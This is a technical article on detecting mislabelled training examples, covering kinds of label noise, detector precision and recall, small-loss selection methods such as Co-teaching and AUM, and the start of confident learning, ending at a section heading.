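# Detecting mislabelled training examples with small-loss selection and confident learning, and how detection accuracy affects the trained model

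## What a mislabelled example is and how a detector is scored

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in the data used to train or test a classifier. Each training example pairs an input, such as a photograph or a row of a table, with a label that names its class. Most training methods treat the labels as correct, but often some are wrong. Brodley and Friedl, in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (1999), traced such errors to subjective judgement, data-entry mistakes, and labellers who lack necessary information, as when nobody can run the medical test that would settle a diagnosis. Well-known research datasets also contain errors. Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification*, mention frogs labelled as cats in CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and meerkats labelled as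 red pandas in the much larger ImageNet.

Training adjusts a model until its predictions match the given labels, right or wrong, and a large neural network has enough capacity to match nearly all of them. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) point out in *Co-teaching* that such a network learns the correct labels first but eventually memorises the wrong ones completely. It then does worse on new data. When Jakubik and colleagues added label errors to CIFAR-10 and trained a standard image network on it, test accuracy was 89.2% with 5% of the training labels wrong, 84.3% with 10% and 76.6% with 20%. But on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, their network scored about 60% at all three noise rates.

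One remedy for wrong labels is to use a detector, which splits the training set into a flagged set of examples it marks as probably mislabelled and a kept set of the rest. Two families of detectors use a classifier's outputs. Small-loss selection keeps the examples whose labels a partly trained model fits best. Confident learning estimates how many examples of each class carry the label of each other class, and flags that many.

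### Four kinds of label noise

The noise rate, η, is the fraction of examples in a dataset whose given label is wrong. Datasets with the same η can differ greatly in how the errors are distributed. The literature mostly deals with four types of label noise, which *Forget or Fine-tune?* (de Santana and Cordeiro, 2026) lists as symmetric, asymmetric, instance-dependent and open-set.

Symmetric noise spreads the wrong labels evenly over all the other classes. A worker who labels at random produces something close to it. With K classes and noise rate η, an example keeps its true label with probability 1 − η and receives each of the K − 1 wrong labels with probability η/(K − 1). Some experimenters draw the replacement label from all K classes, including the true one, which makes the real noise rate lower than the nominal one. For example, a nominal rate of 50% on ten classes leaves 45% of the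 labels wrong.

Asymmetric noise, also known as class-conditional noise, makes some wrong labels more likely than others depending on the true class. In an example from Jakubik and colleagues, a donkey is more likely to be labelled as a horse than as a car. Pairflip noise is the extreme case, in which every mislabelled donkey is labelled "horse". Han and colleagues use it to imitate labellers who confuse only very similar classes, and they consider it much harder than symmetric noise because the right label has a smaller lead over the most common wrong one. At 45% pairflip noise, 55% of donkeys have the right label and 45% have the same wrong label, so the right label leads by 10 percentage points. At 50% symmetric noise with five classes, the right label has 50% and each of the four wrong ones has 12.5%, so the right label leads by 37.5 points even though more of the labels are wrong. Once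 pairflip noise passes 50%, the wrong label outnumbers the right one, and no method can recover the true classes without further assumptions. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) adds that the wrong labels in pair noise are visually plausible, whereas those in symmetric noise are arbitrary.

With instance-dependent noise, the chance of an error depends on the individual example as well as its class. This is probably the most common kind of noise in practice, since people tend to mislabel hard examples. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, produced it deliberately by degrading images and letting a pool of classifiers label them. With less contrast, the fur and snout in a photograph of a dog disappear, and the dog starts to look like a black cat. A handwritten 4 starts to look like a 9 when its open top fills in.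 Song, Kim and colleagues, in the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), cite a statistical test on Clothing1M, a set of about a million clothing photographs, which rejected the hypothesis that its errors are independent of the image. They also note that instance-dependent noise makes correctly labelled examples harder to pick out, because the hard ones look like mislabelled examples to a model. Islam and colleagues found that Co-teaching and another popular training method failed on their degraded images in ways that did not appear at similar noise rates when the errors came from weak labellers.

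Open-set noise consists of examples that carry the label of one of the classes but belong to none of them, so relabelling can't correct them. In *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018) illustrate it with a dataset of two classes, jasmine and cat, in which somebody has labelled a map of a zoo as a cat. Open-set noise arises easily when people collect images with a search engine and use the query as the label. The other three kinds of noise are closed-set, meaning that the right label is one of the classes and a careful person could restore it.

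### When an example counts as mislabelled

Most work in the field assumes that every input has exactly one correct class, and *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) states this assumption explicitly. Under this assumption, a function f assigns the true class to each input x, and an example is mislabelled if its given label differs from f(x).

The simple definition does not work when several labels are plausible. A blurred photograph may not contain enough information to tell a cat from a dog, and two applicants with identical credit records may later behave differently. In such cases the truth is a probability for each class rather than a single class. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) found no earlier attempt at a general definition. In *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, they consider an input that belongs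 to one class with probability 99% and to another with probability 1%, in an example that carries the 1% label. The label may not be a mistake, because it is expected for one in a hundred such inputs. They propose choosing a threshold τ and calling an example mislabelled if the true probability of its label, given the input, is below τ. The 1% label then counts as an error if τ is 5% but not if τ is 0.5%. When each input has only one possible class, the right label has probability 1 and every other label 0, so the threshold gives the same answer as the simple definition.

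The choice of τ depends on what the model is for. Someone who wants high average accuracy loses little by treating rare labels as errors, because the common class is also more likely in the test data. George and colleagues warn that this may work badly for fairness work, which often focuses on the rare cases.

In practice, nobody knows the true probability that the definition relies on. In a region with many examples, nearly all from one class, a label from another class is almost certainly wrong. If the many examples are evenly split between two classes, neither label is an error. With only a handful of examples, an unusual label may be a mistake or a rare but genuine case, and it is impossible to tell which from the data alone. A detector that discards the genuine cases, which Brodley and Friedl call exceptions, removes some of the most informative examples in the set.

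Experimenters usually avoid these problems by taking a dataset they trust, changing some labels themselves, and counting only those changes as errors. This gives exact scores but has a bias. Jakubik and colleagues observe that if the original data already contained errors and a detector finds them, they count as false alarms, so the detector's real precision may be higher than measured.

### Precision, recall and purity

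A detector normally gives every example a score and flags those on the suspicious side of a cut-off. George and colleagues require only that the score rank examples in the same order as the true probabilities of their labels, so it need not be a probability itself. With a fixed cut-off, each example falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is mislabelled and whether it is flagged. Here are the four cells for a fairly good detector on 50,000 examples, of which 20% are mislabelled.

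| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label wrong | 9,000 (true positives) | 1,000 (false negatives) | 10,000 |
| Label right | 1,000 (false positives) | 39,000 (true negatives) | 40,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |

For example, a training set has 50,000 examples, 10,000 of them mislabelled, and a detector flags 10,000 examples, 9,000 of them correctly. Detection precision, p, is the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled, here 90%. Detection recall, r, is the share of mislabelled examples that the detector flags, also 90%. The false negative rate is one minus recall, or 10%. Purity is the share of kept examples whose labels are right, which is 39,000 of 40,000, or 97.5%.

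Papers use the word "precision" for two of these quantities. Jakubik and colleagues mean detection precision. Han and colleagues report "label precision", the fraction of selected labels that are clean, which is purity because their method selects the examples to train on. In a dataset with 10% noise, a detector that flags examples at random has a detection precision of 10%, but its purity is 90% because the kept set is as clean as the whole dataset. A reported precision of 90% could therefore describe this useless detector, if it means purity, or an excellent one, if it means detection precision.

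### How much noise remains

The noise left after removal follows from η, r and p alone. In a set of N examples, ηN are mislabelled, and the detector catches rηN of them. These make up a fraction p of everything it flags, so the flagged set contains ηrN/p examples:

flagged fraction = ηr/p

The detector misses η(1 − r)N errors, all of which stay in the kept set, whose size is N(1 − ηr/p). Dividing one by the other gives

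noise in the kept set = η(1 − r) / (1 − ηr/p)

For the table above, ηr/p = 0.2 × 0.9/0.9 = 0.2, so the detector flags 10,000 of the 50,000 examples and keeps 40,000. It misses 0.2 × 0.1 × 50,000 = 1,000 mislabelled examples, which make up 2.5% of those kept. Removing the flagged examples cuts the noise rate from 20% to 2.5% but also discards 1,000 correctly labelled examples.

Low recall leaves errors in the training set, while low precision shrinks it by removing correct examples. Suppose precision falls by half, to 45%, while recall stays at 90%. The detector now flags 20,000 examples, 11,000 of them correct. The 30,000 kept examples include 1,000 errors, or 3.3%, so the kept set is nearly as clean as before. If recall falls by half instead and precision stays at 90%, the detector flags only 500 correct examples, but 5,500 errors remain among the 45,000 kept examples, or 12.2%.

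The formula also gives a minimum standard for precision, since the kept set is cleaner than the original whenever p is greater than η, meaning that flagged examples are mislabelled more often than examples picked at random. This standard is very low, and meeting it does not mean that the trained model improves, because the model also loses the correctly labelled examples in the flagged set. How much precision is enough in practice depends on the data and on the alternatives to removing the flagged examples.

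Jakubik and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two hypothetical detectors, each applied to 50,000 examples of which 5,000 (10%) are mislabelled. The first has a recall of 100% and a precision of 25%. It flags all 5,000 errors along with 15,000 correct examples, leaving 30,000 examples with no errors. The second has a recall of 70% and a precision of 35%. It flags 3,500 errors and 6,500 correct examples, leaving 38,500 correct examples and 1,500 errors, a noise rate of 3.75%. (These counts are recomputed from the stated recall and precision, which the counts printed in the paper do not match.) They prefer the second detector because it leaves more correct data to learn from. Its advantage is less clear than they suggest, because it keeps 8,500 more correct examples than the first, not the 15,000 implied by the printed counts, and it also keeps 1,500 wrong labels.

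All of this assumes that flagged examples are thrown away. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, instead assume that an expert gives every flagged example its correct label. No examples are removed, so the remaining noise is η(1 − r), or 2.0% in the table's example, and precision affects only the expert's workload. To compare detectors, the paper has each one flag exactly as many examples as there are errors. The flagged fraction ηr/p then equals η, so precision equals recall, and the false negative rate alone describes the detector.

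### Filtering training data with classifiers

The idea of using classifiers to clean their own training data is older than deep learning. Brodley and Friedl built on earlier work with nearest-neighbour methods and proposed a general procedure. It divides the training set into parts and, for each part, trains several different classifiers on the other parts to predict its labels. A majority filter discards an example if more than half of the classifiers predict a label different from the given one, and a consensus filter discards it only if all of them do. The final model trains on the remaining examples.

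A consensus filter discards less correct data than a majority filter but keeps more errors. The size of these differences depends on whether the classifiers make independent mistakes. Suppose each of three classifiers wrongly rejects 20% of the correct labels and wrongly accepts 20% of the bad ones. If their mistakes are independent, a consensus filter, which discards a label only when all three reject it, discards 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the correct labels. A majority filter, which needs only two rejections, discards 10.4%. Because a single acceptance is enough to keep a label, the consensus filter also keeps 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%, of the errors, while the majority filter keeps 10.4%. Real classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same hard examples, so the differences are smaller.

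Brodley and Friedl tested the filters with a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear classifier on five datasets. They asked experts which classes people confuse and swapped labels only between those. One dataset was a land-cover map with 3,063 training locations, each described by satellite readings and assigned to one of eleven classes, such as tundra or grassland. Under the heading "filter precision", they report the share of good data discarded and the share of bad data kept. These are error rates, not precision in the sense used here, but the paper's counts are enough to calculate the usual quantities. The last column gives the test accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which was 87.3% without added noise.

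| Labels wrong | Filter | Flagged | Detection precision | Detection recall | Noise in kept set | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | none | 0 | – | – | 3.5% | 84.2% |
| 3.5% | majority | 569 | 18% | 95% | 0.2% | 87.3% |
| 3.5% | consensus | 266 | 35% | 86% | 0.5% | 87.4% |
| 14.2% | none | 0 | – | – | 14.2% | 76.5% |
| 14.2% | majority | 895 | 40% | 82% | 3.6% | 85.0% |
| 14.2% | consensus | 446 | 57% | 58% | 6.9% | 82.8% |
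| 29.4% | none | 0 | – | – | 29.4% | 67.3% |
| 29.4% | majority | 1,195 | 48% | 63% | 17.8% | 75.0% |
| 29.4% | consensus | 525 | 58% | 34% | 23.5% | 72.9% |

Both filters helped the classifier at every noise level shown, although more than half of the examples the majority filter discarded were correctly labelled. At 14.2% noise, the majority filter discarded 29% of the training set and still brought the classifier to within 2.3 points of its accuracy on the original labels. The consensus filter had better precision throughout, but led to lower classifier accuracy than the majority filter once errors were common. Brodley and Friedl saw the same tendency across their datasets and concluded that, when data are plentiful, keeping bad data does more harm than discarding good data. For small training sets, they recommend the consensus filter.

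The effect of filtering also depends on how much noise there is to remove. On a set of outdoor scenes with no added errors, the majority filter lowered the nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy from 96.2% to 94.6%, and the consensus filter lowered it only to 95.8%.

The fifth dataset shows that a filter can raise test accuracy even when it makes serious mistakes. The dataset ranked days in an Australian bushfire region from 1, no fire, to 8, the most severe. With no noise added, the majority filter cut the days with a fire from 972 to about 49, apparently because the weather measurements did not separate the levels of severity or because the original rankings were too subjective. A decision tree trained on the remaining data scored 70.6% on the test data, up from 62.0% without filtering. Roughly 70% of the test days had no fire, so a tree that almost always predicts "no fire" reaches about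 that score.

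## Small-loss selection: ranking examples by how badly the model fits them

The filters that Brodley and Friedl tested check each label with classifiers that never trained on it. Small-loss selection instead uses a network that is training on the same labels it checks. This works only for a limited time, because networks fit most correct labels before they fit the wrong ones.

A classification network gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The cross-entropy loss of an example is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the example's label. An example whose label gets a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.11, and one whose label gets 5% has a loss of 3.0. Small-loss selection ranks the training examples by this loss, keeps those with low losses and flags the rest.

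### Why networks fit wrong labels later

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues tested whether some training examples are consistently easier to learn than others. They trained a small network on handwritten digits for one epoch (one pass through the training set) from each of 100 random starting points. The network got many digits right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When they replaced the images with random noise, how often the network got each example right varied no more than chance would explain. They concluded that networks first learn simple patterns shared by many examples and only later memorise individual ones, which is now known as the memorisation effect.

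The effect arises because the training algorithm follows the average gradient of a batch of examples. Each example's gradient gives the change to the network's weights that would lower that example's loss fastest. If 60 of 100 cat photographs are labelled "cat" and the other 40 have labels spread over nine other classes, the 60 correct labels produce similar gradients, which add up. The gradients of the 40 wrong labels point in different directions and may cancel each other out, as *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) explains. Once the network fits the correct labels, their gradients shrink and those of the wrong labels dominate the average.

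Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, tested this account on CIFAR-10N-Worst, a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by paid online workers, with about 40% of the labels wrong. Early in training, the updates raised the probability of the true class fastest, even for mislabelled images. Later, the wrong label's probability rose faster. Work from 2020 also proved that gradient-based training of linear models learns correct labels first, according to *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024).

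How long the wrong labels keep a high loss depends on the type of noise. If all 40 mislabelled cats carry the label "dog", their gradients add up too, and the network fits them much sooner. Pan and colleagues say this is why small-loss selection does well on symmetric noise but less well on asymmetric noise and on human errors.

### Co-teaching

Co-teaching, which Han and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the standard example of small-loss selection. It selects examples afresh in every batch while training is under way, and it uses two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. For each batch of 128 examples, the procedure is as follows:

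1. Both networks compute the loss of every example in the batch.
2. Each network selects the share R of the batch on which its own loss is lowest.
3. The first network updates its weights on the examples that the second one selected, and the second network updates on the first one's selection.

The share R, or keep rate, starts at 100% and falls during the first epochs:

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/T_k, 1)

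Here T is the number of epochs completed, τ is the assumed noise rate, and T_k is the number of epochs over which the keep rate falls, which Han and colleagues set to 10. With an assumed noise rate of 50%, each network keeps all 128 examples at the start, 96 after five epochs, and 64 from the tenth epoch on. Training on everything does little harm until the networks begin to memorise the wrong labels, so the method has to drop those labels before then.

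The exchange in step 3 addresses a weakness of selecting with one network. If a single network selects a cat labelled "dog" and trains on it, its loss on that image falls, so it is more likely to select the image again. In Co-teaching, the other network trains on that image instead. The two networks make different mistakes because they start from different weights. If the second network still gives the image a high loss, it will not select the image, and the first network will not train on it in the next round. The exchange slows the build-up of errors but does not stop it, because both networks can learn the same wrong label.

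Han and colleagues compared Co-teaching with a version of MentorNet that trains one network on its own small-loss selection. On CIFAR-10 with 45% pairflip noise, test accuracy was 72.6% for Co-teaching and 58.1% for MentorNet. With 50% symmetric noise, the gap was much smaller, at 74.0% to 71.1%. In *Jump-teaching*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of exchanging selections between networks more directly, by running the same small-loss method with and without the exchange on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise. The exchange helped only slightly.

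### Jump-teaching: one network instead of two

Training two networks takes roughly twice as much compute as training one. Ji and colleagues noticed that the selected examples differ more from epoch to epoch within one network than between two networks trained side by side, so they replaced the second network with an earlier state of the first.

The Jump-teaching method stores a mark for every training example, either "keep" or "flag". When a batch arrives, the network computes new marks for its examples but trains only on those with a "keep" mark from an earlier epoch. The new marks then replace the old ones and are used the next time those examples come up. By then the network has trained on many other batches, so a wrong selection does not immediately reinforce itself.

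Jump-teaching also replaces the ranking by loss. It gives each class a binary code, and the codes of any two classes differ in half their digits. An extra output layer predicts each digit separately, so each example has one loss per digit instead of a single loss. If a cat is labelled "dog" and the network classifies it as a cat, half of the predicted digits match the code for "dog" and half do not, so the losses vary widely. The method keeps an example if the variance of these losses is at most 0.001, or if the network's ordinary prediction agrees with the label. It therefore does not require an assumed noise rate.

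The new score seems to matter more than the delayed marks. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, ordinary small-loss selection with one network reached 59.9%. The delayed marks alone raised this to 69.3%, the new score alone to 72.7%, and the two together to 84.9%. On CIFAR-100, the delayed marks alone added less than one percentage point, while the new score alone added 13.

Jump-teaching processed 4,070 images per second, against 1,810 for Co-teaching and 4,160 for ordinary training. Its accuracy advantage over Co-teaching is probably closer to five percentage points than 25. In the paper's main comparison, again with 50% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, Jump-teaching reached 92.2% and Co-teaching 67.3%. But Pan and colleagues got 87.6% from Co-teaching with the same network architecture and nominal noise rate, perhaps partly because they used held-out data to choose the best epoch.

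### When correct labels have the lower loss

Gui, Wang and Tian (*Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, 2021) worked out when small-loss selection should succeed. They assume that each input has one true class and that the chance of a labelling error depends only on that class. Let T_ij be the probability that an example of true class i is labelled j.

A network that minimises the expected loss over the whole noisy distribution, rather than over a finite training set, can't memorise individual labels. For each input, it outputs the probabilities with which the input's true class receives each label. If 45% of cats are labelled "dog", the network gives every cat a 45% probability of "dog". An example with true class i and label j therefore has a loss of −ln T_ij, where T_ij is the probability that an example of class i is labelled j.

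The theory requires the noise to meet two conditions. First, examples of each class must receive their true label more often than any other label, so T_ii > T_ij for every j ≠ i. The ideal network predicts the true class of every input if and only if this condition holds. Second, examples of class j must receive the label j more often than examples of any other class do, so T_jj > T_ij for every i ≠ j. When both conditions hold, every correctly labelled example has a lower loss than every mislabelled example with the same given label.

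The restriction to examples with the same given label matters when noise is uneven across classes. Suppose 55% of cats are labelled "cat" and 45% "dog", while dogs are always labelled correctly. Of the horses, 40% are labelled "horse", 30% "deer" and 30% "donkey". A cat labelled "dog" has a loss of −ln 0.45 = 0.80, and a correctly labelled horse has a loss of −ln 0.40 = 0.92. A single ranking of the whole dataset would therefore flag the correctly labelled horses before the mislabelled cats. Among the examples labelled "dog", the real dogs have a loss of 0, so the cats rank highest.

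The same example shows why the second condition is necessary. Suppose only 40% of dogs carry the label "dog", with the rest split evenly between "wolf" and "fox". "Dog" is still the most frequent label for dogs, so the first condition holds. But correctly labelled dogs now have a loss of 0.92, higher than the 0.80 of the cats labelled "dog", so ranking by loss within the label wrongly treats the dogs as more suspect than the cats.

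A real network approximates the ideal one. Gui and colleagues prove that the order still holds if each of the network's probabilities is off by less than half the difference between T_jj and the T_ij of the mislabelled example. With 45% pairflip noise, the difference is 0.55 − 0.45, so the limit is 5 percentage points. With 50% symmetric noise on five classes, it is almost 19 points. A network that has memorised its training labels is far from the ideal one, so the theorem does not justify using losses from the end of a long training run. It also does not cover instance-dependent noise, which Gui and colleagues leave to future work.

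Gui and colleagues also recommend averaging each example's loss over training. Networks learn from random batches, so an example's loss can fluctuate between epochs, and a correctly labelled example may briefly have a higher loss than a mislabelled one. Their method trains on all the data, recording every example's loss after each epoch. It then ranks the examples within each given label by mean loss, keeps slightly fewer than the noise rate suggests, and trains on those. On CIFAR-10 with noise between similar classes, at a rate of 40% in the affected classes, the purity of the selected data was 90.6% for Co-teaching, 92.0% with the mean loss, and 95.0% with the mean loss ranked within each label.

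### Mean loss, logit margin and averaged probability

Several scores use a network's outputs over the whole of training. Let y be the given label of an example, p_y(t) the probability the network gives that label at epoch t, and z_k(t) the logit of class k. Over T epochs, three simple scores are

mean loss = (1/T) Σ −ln p_y(t)

averaged probability = (1/T) Σ p_y(t)

averaged logit margin = (1/T) Σ [max over k ≠ y of z_k(t) − z_y(t)]

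A high average loss, a low average probability and a high average logit margin all suggest a wrong label. In *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) subtract the logits in the opposite order and call the average the area under the margin (AUM), so a low AUM is equivalent to a high average logit margin.

The following made-up example has three epochs and three classes. An unusual-looking dog is correctly labelled "dog", and the network learns this label slowly. A cat is mislabelled "dog", and the network memorises that label in the last epoch.

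| | Dog labelled "dog" | Cat labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for dog, cat and truck, epoch 1 | 0.5, 1.0, 0 | 0, 2.0, 0 |
| Epoch 2 | 1.5, 1.0, 0 | 0.5, 3.0, 0 |
| Epoch 3 | 2.0, 1.0, 0 | 3.0, 1.0, 0 |
| Loss in the last epoch | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Mean loss | 0.73 | 1.68 |
| Averaged probability | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Averaged logit margin | −0.33 | 0.83 |

The dog looks more suspicious when the two are ranked by their loss in the last epoch. The averaged logit margin ranks the cat as more suspicious, because the network gave "cat" a much higher score than "dog" for the first two epochs. The mean loss and the averaged probability also rank the two correctly, so the correct ranking here comes from averaging over epochs.

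The logit margin can also rank examples differently from the loss within a single epoch, because it compares the label's logit with only the largest of the other logits. Suppose there are ten classes, and a correctly labelled but difficult example has a logit of 1 for its label and 0.5 for each of the other nine. Its label has a probability of only 15%, so its loss is 1.87, but the label still has the highest logit and the logit margin is −0.5. A mislabelled example has a logit of 1 for its label, 2 for its true class and −3 for the rest. Its loss is lower, at 1.35, but its logit margin is higher, at 1. For this kind of reason, Pleiss and colleagues expect AUM to confuse difficult examples with mislabelled ones less often than the loss does.

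Because the loss has no upper limit, one very bad epoch can dominate an example's average. In *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021) reduce this effect by replacing each loss ℓ with ln(1 + ℓ + ℓ²/2) before averaging. A loss of 0.5 hardly changes, but a loss of 5 shrinks to 2.9. In another version, they remove outlying losses. Averaging probabilities instead of losses avoids the problem because each epoch's value lies between 0 and 1.

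### Choosing the cut-off

Using the ranking requires choosing how many examples to flag. The simplest rule is to flag a fixed fraction τ, equal to the assumed noise rate, as Han and colleagues do in Co-teaching. They assume that the rate is known and suggest estimating it from validation data if it is not.

Assuming the wrong noise rate limits detection precision or recall, however good the ranking is. The flagged fraction is ηr/p, so flagging a fraction τ of the examples gives a recall of r = pτ/η. The next table applies this to 50,000 examples with a true noise rate of 20%, assuming a perfect ranking.

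| Assumed noise rate | Flagged | Detection precision | Detection recall | Noise in kept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 100% | 50% | 11.1% |
| 15% | 7,500 | 100% | 75% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 25% | 12,500 | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| 30% | 15,000 | 67% | 100% | 0% |

Overestimating the noise rate discards more correctly labelled examples, but when the ranking is imperfect it also removes mislabelled ones that rank just below the ideal cut-off. Han and colleagues varied the assumed rate for Co-teaching on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 50% symmetric noise. Test accuracy was 75.9% when they assumed half the true rate, 91.3% at the true rate, and 98.6% at 1.25 times the true rate. At 1.5 times the true rate, the networks trained on only a quarter of each batch and accuracy fell to 79.4%. With 20% noise, accuracy was still rising at 1.5 times the true rate,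 where it reached 99.4%. Digits are easy to learn from few examples, so an overestimate may reduce accuracy more on harder data.

Another way to set the cut-off is to fit a mixture model to the losses. The model treats the distribution of losses as the sum of two bell-shaped curves, a low-loss curve for correct labels and a high-loss curve for wrong ones. Fitting estimates the centre, width and size of each curve, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an example belongs to the low-loss group. Suppose 70% of the examples belong to a group with mean loss 0.3 and standard deviation 0.2, and 30% to a group with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.6. An example with a loss of 0.7 has a 91% chance of belonging to the low-loss group, and one with a loss of 1.0 has a 6% chance. A 50% cut-off would keep the first example and flag the second.

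A mixture model doesn't require an assumed noise rate, because the size of its high-loss group is an estimate of that rate. DivideMix selects examples by fitting two Gaussian curves, then uses the flagged examples without their labels. Other researchers use beta distributions, which can be skewed. Both versions need the two groups to separate clearly. The mixture model has no group for correctly labelled examples with a high loss, so it tends to group them with the mislabelled ones.

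Pleiss and colleagues find a cut-off for AUM by adding errors of their own. AUM values vary between datasets, so a fixed cut-off such as zero would not work. With 40% noise, most CIFAR-10 examples with a negative AUM were mislabelled, but on CIFAR-100 up to 40% of the correct examples had a negative AUM as well. The procedure is as follows:

1. Add an extra class that does not really exist to the c real ones.
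2. Pick N/(c + 1) of the N training examples at random and give them the label of the extra class. For 45,000 images in ten classes, this means about 4,090 images.
3. Train the network until the point where the training schedule first lowers the learning rate, which is the size of the weight updates, and compute the AUM of every example.
4. Find the value below which 99% of the deliberately mislabelled examples fall.
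5. Flag every other example whose AUM is at or below that value.

Every example in the extra class is certainly mislabelled, whereas a random label from one of the real classes might accidentally correct an existing error. The examples chosen in step 2 lose their original labels, so the first run gives no information about those labels, and a second run with a different random choice is used to check them. Each run stops about halfway through normal training, so the two together take about as much compute as training one network.

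If real errors behave like the deliberate ones, this cut-off catches about 99% of them, which is plausible for symmetric noise. It can miss more errors when the mislabelled images resemble each other, as when trucks are labelled "automobile". The network can learn that wrong label faster than it learns the extra class, whose images are drawn at random from every class and have little in common.

### Correct examples that look mislabelled

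An unusual but correctly labelled example can have a high loss for as long as a mislabelled one. Selecting examples during training makes this worse. The network doesn't train on rejected examples, so their loss may never fall and the method keeps rejecting them. Whole groups of unusual examples can be excluded from training this way.

To give rejected examples another chance, Xia and colleagues subtract a bonus from each example's mean loss, with a larger bonus for examples the method has seldom selected. The bonus is approximately σ²t/n, where t is the number of recorded losses, n is the number of times the method selected the example in that period, and σ² is a small number they tune. With σ² = 0.1 and five recorded losses, the full formula gives a bonus of 0.56 to an example selected once and 0.10 to one selected every time. Once the network has trained on an example, its loss should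 fall faster if the label is correct.

To test this, Xia and colleagues removed 99% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST, so that these digits made up about 1% of the remaining data, and then added 10% asymmetric noise. The rare digits made up 0.09% of the examples Co-teaching selected and 0.60% of those the new method selected. The new method still underrepresented them, but its test accuracy was nearly 30 points higher than that of the other methods.

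Most small-loss methods start from a small set of examples that are probably correct. *Late Stopping* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2023) instead starts with the whole training set and gradually removes the examples that the network learns last. It counts an example as learned once the network has predicted its given label for a certain number of epochs in a row. When the network has learned all but a few percent of the training set, the method discards the unlearned examples and starts again with a new network. It repeats this until it has removed as many examples as the assumed noise rate implies.

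The difference from ranking by loss was largest on CIFAR-100 with 40% instance-dependent noise. Of the 5,000 examples with the highest loss, only 43% were mislabelled, hardly more than in a random sample, compared with 92% of the 5,000 that the network learned last. This comparison puts ranking by loss at a disadvantage, because Yuan and colleagues deliberately train the network long enough for it to memorise many wrong labels. They also used Late Stopping to reduce the noise rate from 40% to 20%. This removed 0.3% of the correctly labelled examples on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, but 8% on CIFAR-100 with instance-dependent noise. Training on CIFAR-100 took 9.5 hours with Late Stopping, compared with 3.3 hours with Co-teaching.

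Pan and colleagues propose a second test for high-loss examples, called Confidence Tracking, which uses how the network's predictions change during training. For a difficult dog with the correct label, the probability of "dog" may be low but usually rises faster than that of any other class. For a cat labelled "dog", the probability of "cat" rises slightly faster than that of "dog". After every epoch, the method records the gap between the probability of the given label and that of each other class. It then uses the Mann–Kendall test, a standard statistical test for trends, to check whether each gap is growing. If all of them are, the method treats the label as probably correct.

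Confidence Tracking adds examples to the original selection, so the final set contains every example that passes either test. When Pan and colleagues combined it with a Gaussian mixture model on CIFAR-100, the share of correctly labelled examples kept rose from 69% to 82% on average over four noise settings, while purity fell from 96.8% to 95.4%. Average test accuracy over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rose from 76.9% to 78.5%. The gains were larger for asymmetric noise and human errors than for symmetric noise, where the loss already separates correctly labelled examples from mislabelled ones fairly well.

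### Wrong labels that look correct

The network can also learn a wrong label early. Yuan and colleagues found that many of the mislabelled images left in the training set after Late Stopping looked like typical members of the wrong class. When the researchers corrected the labels and retrained the network, these images moved about 25% further down the ranking by both loss and learning time, which indicates that the wrong labels had been easier to learn than the right ones.

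None of the methods above handles such errors well. A second network will probably make the same mistake if the image resembles the wrong class. Averaging the loss over all epochs does not help when the loss is low from the start, and Confidence Tracking cannot remove these images because it only adds examples to the kept set. Yuan and colleagues consider these images a problem for every method that selects examples in this way. Finding them requires information from outside the training run, such as a person's review of labels the network fits well.

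A deliberate attack can produce the same problem. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern, such as a coloured square, to some of the training images and gives them all the same label. The trained model then predicts that label whenever the square appears. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with random label noise. Randomly mislabelled examples have nothing in common, so the network has to memorise them one at a time. The square is a consistent pattern, so the network learns it easily and applies it to new images.

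The memorisation effect therefore helps the attacker. The gradients of the images with the square add up just as those of correctly labelled images do, so the loss on these images should fall early and small-loss selection should keep them. Selection may even strengthen the attack, because removing other images raises the share of attacked ones. If 500 of 50,000 training images contain the square and the method flags 10,000 others, that share rises from 1% to 1.25% in the kept set. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) instead tries to isolate such images during training by looking for atypical learning behaviour. In this kind of search, an unusually low loss must also count as suspicious.

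## Confident learning: counting label errors class by class

Small-loss selection usually needs an assumed noise rate, and a single ranking of the whole dataset can fail when some classes are noisier than others. Confident learning estimates the number of errors from the data, separately for each pair of classes, and applies a different threshold to each class. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) introduced the method, which builds on older ways of counting errors. It needs only the given labels and predicted probabilities, so it works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

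### From predicted probabilities to an error count

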